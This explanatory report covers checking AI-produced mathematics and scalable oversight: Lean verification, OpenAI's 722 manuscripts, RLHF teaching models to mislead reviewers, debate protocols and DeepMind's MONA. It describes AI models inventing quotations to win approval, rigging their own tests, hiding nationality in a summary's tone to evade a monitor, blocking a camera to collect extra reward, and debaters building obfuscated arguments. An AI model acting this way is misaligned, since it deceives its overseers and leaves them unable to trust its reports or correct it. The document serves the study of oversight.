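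In another case, the manuscript and the Lean proof use different arguments to show that two solutions with the same force must be identical, which statement C requires. At one step, the manuscript relies on a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operators and gets a different bound.

### Which claims rest on the written proof

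Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They argue that the Lean proof does not guarantee that the written proof is right, though they do not claim that it is wrong. Mathematicians still need to review the written proof as they would any other.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* described the Lean version as a formalisation of the argument that anyone can check by machine. OpenAI's code repository describes its contents more narrowly, as formalisations of the "results". That description is accurate for the main theorem, but a reader could easily think it covers every lemma in the paper.

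The later paper *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) builds on OpenAI's main theorem. It alters an ordinary smooth flow in a small region, inserts a copy of the blowup there and adjusts the force to match. This construction requires only that the theorem be true, so an error in the written proof would not affect it as long as the Lean theorem states the same thing as the written one.

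Constantin and colleagues proved their theorem independently, but to apply it to OpenAI's flow they needed details such as the shape of the core. They took these details from statements throughout the manuscript without verifying them. If one of those statements were wrong, their theorem would still be true, but it might not apply to the flow in the Lean proof.

Mathematicians also read proofs for ideas they can use elsewhere. Bastounis and colleagues quote a September 2026 declaration, initiated by 25 Fields medalists, which argues that solving problems is only a proxy for conceptual understanding. Lean cannot supply that understanding, and a written proof can do so only if it is correct and readable. Lei and Ren's two papers are therefore useful evidence about the written proof, but they do not check it line by line because they replace part of the treatment of the core with their own model.

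Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating the accepted Lean proof back into ordinary language doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody would then have to check the new translation. But an error in that translation would only mislead readers about the proof, and the theorem would still be proved.

### Why nobody can guarantee a faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also make a theoretical claim. Suppose a textbook considers an equation with whole-number coefficients that depends on a number n, such as

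x + y − n = 0.

It defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, including 0. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This identity holds for every number r, but the statement makes sense only if N exists. N does not exist in this example, because x = n and y = 0 is a solution for every n.

A careless Lean translation can hide the problem, because Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The translation would set N to 0 and r to 1, and the kernel would accept the identity. A faithful translator would have to notice that N does not exist and refuse to continue.

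The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop, and no program can do this correctly in every case. Deciding whether N exists is even harder, because for equations with at least nine unknowns besides n, even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not always decide. For any single n, the machine could tell whether the equation has a solution by determining whether a search for one would ever stop. But to establish that N does not exist, it would have to check every n. Bastounis and colleagues extend the argument to show that faithful translation in general is harder than any computational problem.

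This rules out a translator that handles every possible text correctly. It shows little about how often translators fail on ordinary papers. Human translators face the same difficulty. A mathematician given this definition would normally ask for a proof that N exists before using it, and an AI system could do the same or mark the passage as unresolved.

In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. A member of the Lean community examined one book, in which Meta reported formalising 56 per cent of the target statements, and could not find any translated statement without a fatal error. Meta had mainly used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

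The errors in that book were in the statements, so Lean could verify every proof without establishing what the book claimed. This risk is lower for the Navier–Stokes theorem, because it is a single prominent statement that specialists have good reason to compare with Fefferman's text. That comparison is much harder to organise for hundreds of theorems.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An average result took about as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours.

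OpenAI's claims include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathematicians have not confirmed either proof. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that unformalised results may contain errors. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

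If each manuscript has one main result, that leaves about 420 for people to check in full. For the other 300 or so, someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the paper's claim.

### One sign error and three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after their release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument.

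OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer statements of what each result depends on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae's later report credits outside experts.

The three withdrawals came from one mistake, so they are weak evidence about the overall error rate, but they show how an error spreads to papers that depend on it. Suppose each new argument has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and each paper in a chain relies on the one before. The first result then has a 95 per cent chance of being secure, the second about 90 per cent (0.95²), and the third about 86 per cent (0.95³). A reviewer who checked only the new argument in the third paper would miss most of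 the risk, which comes from the two earlier papers.

A complete Lean proof removes this risk because the kernel also checks every earlier result that the proof uses. If the author instead adds an earlier result as an axiom, the new theorem is only as reliable as that axiom. If a definition is mistranslated, however, the theorems built on it remain formally valid, but all of them may mean something other than what readers believe.

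Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised to see an error spread between manuscripts. He thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. It could also have prioritised formalising the results that the largest number of other manuscripts rely on.

### More proofs than reviewers

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae reports that he found seven relevant and only one formally verified. If he meant one of those seven, the difference from 42 per cent could be due to chance, since a random sample of seven would contain at most one verified paper about 13 per cent of the time. The verified share may also vary between fields.

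Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Opinions of the writing also vary. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

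Poor writing makes proofs slower to check. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a senior colleague could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it at once as a journal reviewer, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). An unreadable proof may still be correct, however. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results, and its output labelled the result a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence against the result, because a less capable model may mislabel a sound proof that is too hard for it to check.

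Even the list of abstracts runs to about 40 pages. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each of the roughly 420 unformalised manuscripts, one person would take about 16 years to check them all. Many specialists could share the work, but only a few people may be qualified to review any one manuscript, and they have their own research to do.

On 29 September, an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, published recommendations asking AI companies to be more transparent when they release results, including about the model they used. OpenAI consulted the panel before the October release and published summaries of some of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and the number of problems attempted. It did not publish its prompts or name the model. International Business Times Australia reports that the panel has not endorsed the results.

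Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. This would help reviewers judge the unformalised proofs, especially if OpenAI included the model's wrong attempts. The more plausible but wrong proofs a model writes, the more of them will pass the same internal review.

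## Human reviewers and convincing wrong answers

The proof checker Lean rejects a false proof however persuasive it looks. Most of what AI systems write has no Lean version, so a person has to decide whether to accept it. Reviewers are often short of time, and AI companies train their models partly on reviewers' approval, so a model can learn to write wrong answers that reviewers accept.

### How approval rewards hidden errors

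Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the chatbot's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the ratings. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model acts as the verifier, and it tends to miss the same errors as the raters.

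Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Of the 50 wrong answers, 30 contain an obvious error and 20 contain a hidden one. Reviewers approve 90 per cent of the right answers, 20 per cent of the obviously wrong ones and 80 per cent of those with hidden errors. They approve 67 answers, 22 of them wrong.

Now suppose training changes only how the model writes, so that 20 of the obvious errors become hidden. Reviewers then approve 79 answers, 34 of them wrong. The approval rate has risen by 12 percentage points although the model gives no more correct answers than before, and reviewers now accept 68 per cent of the wrong answers instead of 44 per cent.

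If a precise-looking statistic leads reviewers to approve a wrong answer, training makes such statistics more common, even if the model has no intention to deceive. Similarly, Sakana's search favoured kernels that did the least work.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem (34 on average).

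For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Reviewers in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with a reviewer's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two reviewers' verdicts.

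The reviewers were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, and could run the programs on their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Reviewers' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that reviewers accepted |
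|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, reviewers ended up wrong more than half the time.

Carelessness doesn't explain the change. Reviewers used the full three minutes to check answers to reading questions before and after the model's training. They took slightly longer to check the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71 and 90 per cent of reviewers made more mistakes after the model's training, depending on the case.

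Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models got more answers right and misled reviewers far less often. The original models could therefore have improved at the tasks, but their reward had trained them to win approval.

### What the reviewers missed

Before RLHF, the reading model's wrong answers were often easy to spot because it cited irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After RLHF it argued more consistently, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it was asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, and it wrongly answered that publishers would gain money. It supported this with made-up quotations about benefits to the British and Australian economies. A reviewer agreed, citing statistics that did not concern publishers' income.

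After training, the programs were harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. Reviewers had to rely more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. For one problem, the program from before training passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests but failed the first test its reviewer tried. The program from after training passed only 26.8 per cent of the official tests, yet it passed every test its reviewer wrote.

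The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the RLHF model's internal activity, but their method did little better than guessing. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when it saw a particular trigger. The difference may be because a model trained to sabotage code has an internal signal for doing so, which a model that has drifted towards convincing mistakes may lack.

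### Time limits and reviewers' skill

The reviewers had three minutes, but the passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. They therefore had to rely on the model's argument and look for parts of the text that supported it. The dataset's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers can settle these questions. The experiment shows how hurried reviewers fail. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare reviewers of different ability.

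But giving raters more time during training may not be enough. The model trained on ratings of similar arguments still became more misleading, even though the raters had no time limit. It may have exploited the reward model's mistakes in predicting those ratings, rather than the raters' own mistakes. Wen and colleagues also point out that much of the feedback companies use comes from anonymous people who spend about a minute on each answer.

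The programming result is open to a different objection. The researchers trained the model to pass easy tests and then had it judged by people who write easy tests, so the result is weaker evidence about human approval in general. But the model had not seen the reviewers' tests before, and a company that trained a model on such reviewers' verdicts would create much the same incentive.

The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters each. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but those it did make could be harder to spot. Iyengar found this pattern with automated tests, where a far larger share of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed than of Vicuna's.

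### Experts who already knew the question

Reviewers who know more and have several days to spend are harder to mislead. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model for each project, plus extra computing for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

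In one project, an agent tested whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. A model might therefore have scored high only because it had picked up the vocabulary. The reviewer, David Africa, also objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked its five main traits and that the results did not extend to a set of ten. He gave the paper 2 out of 6.

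The goal of the other project was to build an alarm that warns when a model for analysing tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well and concluded that no internal signal would help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent instead recommended an alarm that closely resembled published methods. Its score fell from 0.76 on artificial changes in the data to 0.60 on real ones (0.5 is no better than chance). Nguyen gave the paper 1 out of 6.

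AI reviewers had already found most of these faults. Each agent could send its drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. These reviewers criticised the hand-picked traits, the word counts and the general conclusion drawn from a few failed signals, and they never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

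That does not show that AI reviewers can replace the experts. Both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. The AI reviews also listed the decisive faults among many minor ones.

The agents' papers were wrong but not convincing. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better verdict, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the results contradicted them. An agent trained on thousands of reviewers' scores might learn to present the same weak experiments much more persuasively, and this study does not show whether the experts would still notice the weaknesses.

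The reviewers might also have been unfair to an unfamiliar approach, since they knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper, in a side comment that he said he would leave out of a formal review. But both reviewers found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own. Their main complaints were about the evidence and would have applied to any approach.

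Ordinary expert review is less reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers independently. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Few fields can spare days of a specialist's time for every paper, as the backlog of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts shows.

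### Debate between two models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to get more use from a small amount of human judgement. Two AI systems argue about an answer before a judge who may know less than either of them. The judge's verdict rewards one system and penalises the other, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first model defends the function by tracing its steps. The second disputes a step that uses a software library, and the argument narrows to which version of the library is installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest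 of the program.

Each round of such a debate breaks a disputed claim into smaller claims and continues with one of them. If every claim divides into four and the debate lasts ten rounds, the full argument contains about a million final steps (4^10), but the judge has to check only one. This works if the honest debater can tell in each round which smaller claim contains the error.

### Results with human and AI judges

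*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that in early experiments on QuALITY, the source of Wen and colleagues' reading task, debate often failed to make judges more accurate than simpler methods did. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in studies from 2023 and 2024, most of which used language models as judges.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' answers before and after a debate, to separate the debate's effect from what the judges already believed. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, so they were still wrong in more than four cases out of ten. If debate had no effect, a change in accuracy this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

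The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. But the reported p-value for that comparison is 1.0, so the test does not support the claim.

Judges who were highly confident after the debate were right more often, so confidence could help people decide which verdicts to trust. It may stop being a useful guide if debaters are trained to win. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, RLHF increased the number of wrong answers that reviewers accepted with complete confidence.

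*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues back. The judges were AI models, and the problems were in code, logic and mathematics. Debate led to better verdicts than consultancy only when the judge was fairly capable.

An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* attributed most of the benefit of debate to judges accepting fewer wrong answers, the error that RLHF made worse in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Most of the improvement came from the critic's first message, and removing the later replies made almost no difference. A single critical review may therefore achieve much of what a full debate does, at least when nobody has trained the debaters to win. The results also depended on whether judges treated the criticism as a reason to check the answer or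 simply deferred to it.

The judge could still fail as the gap in ability between the judge and the AI system grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues used four games to model ways of overseeing a stronger AI system. For a given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

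### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. Debaters defending wrong answers found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later. For AI debaters, the new rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its answer accordingly.

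Researchers found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. These are wrong arguments in which both sides know there is a mistake, but neither can find it.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test can prove that it has smaller factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that no prime factor is below some number X and that none is above it. At least one of these is false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, which is impractical for a number this large. Dividing the ranges further does not help. A judge who checks one small range will almost certainly find no factor there, and the dishonest argument will appear to hold.

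Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would work in practice, because a judge could learn that factorising is hard and become suspicious. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart, partly because the honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments had about 30 steps each with less than half of either written out. When the debaters had narrowed their disagreement to a single step, one might call it certain and the other 96 per cent likely. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step.

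Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 99.9 per cent chance of picking a correct one, and would have to check 500 steps for an even chance of finding the error. If an honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument.

A debater can build such an argument without knowing where it fails. Barnes and Christiano describe a debater who picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then assumes the claim and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, some of the claims will probably be false, but the debater need not know which. Training that rewards winning could favour this method.

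One way to avoid the problem is to make the AI system write out its whole argument in steps that a person can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to produce, even when the system's own calculation is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change what the second debater has to do. The first debater, called the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The second, called the estimator, only has to give the probability that each claim is true, rather than find the false one. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low.

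In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim and the prover receives

a · (J − p).

Here p is the estimator's probability, and J is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not. The prover sets a to 1 to indicate that p is too low, −1 to indicate that it is too high, and 0 to indicate no objection. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose a dishonest prover's argument needs ten claims to be true, but exactly one is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true, but also says that exactly one is false, so it rejects the argument. If the prover picks a claim and says that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. In an ordinary debate, the honest side would have to find the false claim.

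Earlier rounds follow the same principle, but compare the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the smaller claims. Because the possible rewards grow each round, an honest prover can recover its earlier losses once the estimator contradicts itself or a person judges the final claim.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that an honest prover can win rests on two main assumptions. The prover must be able to answer all the smaller questions correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the supporting claims rarely change the conclusion. More precisely, if each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

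Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Overturning that majority means reversing a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25 per cent chance of being reversed and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps, one randomly placed error always breaks it, but each step has only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100.

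The protocol may reject a true answer if the prover can find only unstable arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept such false rejections to avoid approving obfuscated arguments. Many mathematical proofs depend on every step, so the researchers suggest using Lean for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

For dishonest provers, the proof does not need stability. It shows that some estimator can, on average, keep the prover from gaining by its wrong answers. But the amount of computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 4,096 for four claims and more than a billion for ten, so each round can include only a few. The proof's procedure for constructing the estimator also needs the correct answers, which nobody has for the hard problems that debate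 is meant to settle, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good estimator.

The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated the main theorem's proof. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the mistake.

### Tests of trained debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and estimator roles, but the models did not learn the honest strategies that the theory predicts. Some provers exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and in other cases the two sides settled into play that revealed nothing about the right answer. These results cast doubt on whether current training methods can find the good strategies that the theorem says exist and would be rewarded, though they do not contradict the theorem itself. Larger models or different training might do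 better.

Theorists are still studying when arguments are stable enough, for instance in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says there is no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar methods in production.

Wen and colleagues noted that most work on AI help for reviewers had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Researchers could run that test by repeating that team's experiment with extra groups of reviewers. One group would see a single message from an AI critic and another would see a full debate, within the same time limit. The researchers would also need to train the critic on reviewers' verdicts, since otherwise only the model under review would have learned to persuade reviewers.

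## MONA: training an AI to take only steps whose merit an overseer can foresee

Debate can help people judge arguments they could not check alone, but some plans may be too unfamiliar to judge even with help. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a training method that gives an AI system no reason to learn such plans.

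### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning can also train agents on tasks that take many steps. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that gives the highest average value of

r(s₁, a₁) + γ · r(s₂, a₂) + γ² · r(s₃, a₃) + …

Here s₁ and a₁ are the current state and action, the later terms cover the rest of the task, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. An action that earns nothing at the time can become more likely if high rewards follow it. An agent can therefore learn to sacrifice a piece in chess, or to disable a sensor that would have lowered its later rewards.

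MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r_I(s₁, a₁) + r_A(s₁, a₁).

The term r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the approval of an overseer, the person or system that scores the agent's actions. This approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, which the overseer must make without seeing what the action leads to. Later rewards don't affect how training adjusts the current action. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer recognises each step as useful.

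The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are needed to gain the undeserved reward and neither is enough alone.

### A two-step example

In one experiment, an agent first writes ten tests for a programming problem, such as sorting a list, and then writes a program to pass them. A second model scores the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how many different cases they cover. In the agent's reward, this score counts a tenth as much as the share of tests the program passes, and each character of code subtracts 0.002.

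If the tests include unsorted lists, the program has to end with `return sorted(A)`. But the agent can test the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 ten times. That list is already in order, so a program that ends with `return A` passes every test, and it is eight characters shorter.

Both sets of tests are correct, so each earns 0.1. Both programs pass all their tests, but the shorter one's reward is 8 × 0.002 = 0.016 higher. With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards from the two steps and favours the repeated test, even though the program no longer sorts anything. The gain is larger on harder problems. If the agent's honest program would pass only seven of ten varied tests, switching to a trivial test raises its reward by 0.3.

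Under MONA, only the 0.1 counts when training adjusts how the agent writes tests, so the repeated test has no advantage. It has no disadvantage either, as Filan (2025) objected in an interview with David Lindner, one of the method's designers. If the two sets earn the same, the result depends on which tests the model tends to write anyway. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably marked repetitive tests down a little, as a person would. If it gave them 0.95 instead of 1, the repeated test would earn the agent 0.005 less, which is enough for MONA to favour varied tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning would still favour the repeated test, because the 0.016 gain outweighs that loss.

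Farquhar and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to influence the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but nothing later. The theorem covers only the incentives that training creates, so a model that had picked up some other goal might still carry out a long exploit.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Both experiments with language models used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Agents trained with MONA and those trained the ordinary way received the same scores at each step. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step also affected the training of the first.

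In the programming task, the ordinary agent began repeating one trivial test after about 500 training steps. Later it settled on programs that returned the same value whatever the input. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on tests not used in training. The researchers had told both agents to act as bad programmers, because Gemini was already too good at these problems to show much improvement. Without that instruction, the ordinary agent still learned the exploit, while the MONA agent learned nothing new.

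The second task was to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The agent first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the loan from that summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Comparing income with expenses gave the right answer only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

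In the blog post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the ordinary agent scored nearly 1, although the monitor hardly ever penalised it, while the MONA agent scored about 0.4. When the researchers switched only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply but the MONA agent's did not.

The ordinary agent had hidden the nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described her finances favourably when the application listed her as Welsh, but warned that she had very little left over when it listed her as English.

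The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training began, so the monitor may not be why the agent hid what it was doing. In one run they accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the agent earned more for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. The comparison with MONA still holds because both agents started from the same model.

The third task took place on a grid of 16 squares with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, and the task ended when the camera detected a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in only one box, but it could get more reward by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

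To produce the approval, the researchers trained another agent to push in just one box, then calculated how much reward that agent could expect from each position. Blocking the camera did not help that agent, so doing so earned no extra approval. With this approval, MONA agents learned to push in one box, while ordinary agents learned to block the camera. MONA does more than keep agents from discovering the exploit, since it also removed the exploit from an agent that already used it every time.

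In a fourth task, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but did not keep it up under either method, so there was no lasting exploit for MONA to prevent. In the tasks where MONA did help, the researchers had designed the exploit to be easy to learn and observe. Lindner told Filan that nobody would build a real coding agent the way they had built theirs.

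### Letting later outcomes count

MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning are the two ends of a scale. Methods in between train the AI on the actual rewards over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, plus the overseer's forecast for what comes after. On the grid, Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon from one step to the full 50.

When the approval was accurate, a horizon of one step was enough for the agent to do the task properly. As the horizon grew, agents began to block the camera, starting with the positions from which the exploit took the fewest moves. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with a short horizon often failed at the task. A longer horizon made up for these errors, and agents with horizons in a certain range still did the task without blocking the camera. Lindner remembered this range as roughly five to 15 steps.

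The range was wider when an agent needed more boxes to block the camera, because the exploit then took longer to yield reward. Developers of a real system would not know how many steps its shortest exploit takes, so they would have to choose a cautious horizon.

A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable, but not always. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only one step chooses the first path, which is better overall (91 against −91). An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9 and chooses the second path, which is worse overall. An agent that counts all three chooses the first path again. Similarly, a short horizon cannot guarantee safety, because the first step of a long exploit may happen to look good in the short term.

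### The unexpected solutions that MONA gives up

An overseer who cannot see the point of a sound step will not approve it. Suppose the courier firm's planning agent can begin in one of three ways, with these invented scores:

| First step | Measured reward that follows | Real value to the firm | Overseer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the dispatcher's usual round | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Split a district between morning and afternoon | 8 | 8 | 3 |
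| Delete two remote addresses from the database | 10 | −5 | 1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours deleting the addresses, because the rounds that follow are shorter. MONA favours the usual round, which avoids the harmful step but also loses the improvement from splitting the district. If the firm could measure real value accurately, ordinary training would find the best of the three. MONA therefore sacrifices the most performance where people can verify the result of a plan, and is most useful where they cannot.

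Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make AlphaGo's move 37 difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, is less sure. He thinks a strong amateur would not have rated the move highly in advance, but a top professional might have. Lee Sedol took it seriously as soon as he saw it. Some other surprising moves by Go programs make sense to experts once they look about ten moves ahead.

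An overseer only has to recognise a good step, which is often easier than thinking of one. Lindner said that he often approves research proposals that he would not have come up with himself. The paper also includes a proof that MONA can improve on its overseer. If the approval for a step equals the reward that an expert could earn after it, the MONA agent earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. At each step, the agent can pick the expert's choice or one that would let the expert earn more reward.

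Experiments are needed to show how far an AI trained this way can surpass its overseer. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval of its moves, then measuring how much better than the amateur it becomes. Because the winner of a Go game can be determined reliably, the experiment would also show how much weaker the program is than one trained in the ordinary way.

Farquhar and colleagues think the loss is probably worth accepting for systems far more capable than people. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can usually still notice reward hacking and correct the reward. They make an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

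### When the overseer approves the exploit

The protection weakens as approval depends more on real outcomes. In the safest version, overseers ask whether a step would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out any plan they could not carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for the overseer to forecast how useful the step will be to the agent. At the other extreme, an overseer could let the agent finish the task and base approval on the final reward, but that would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

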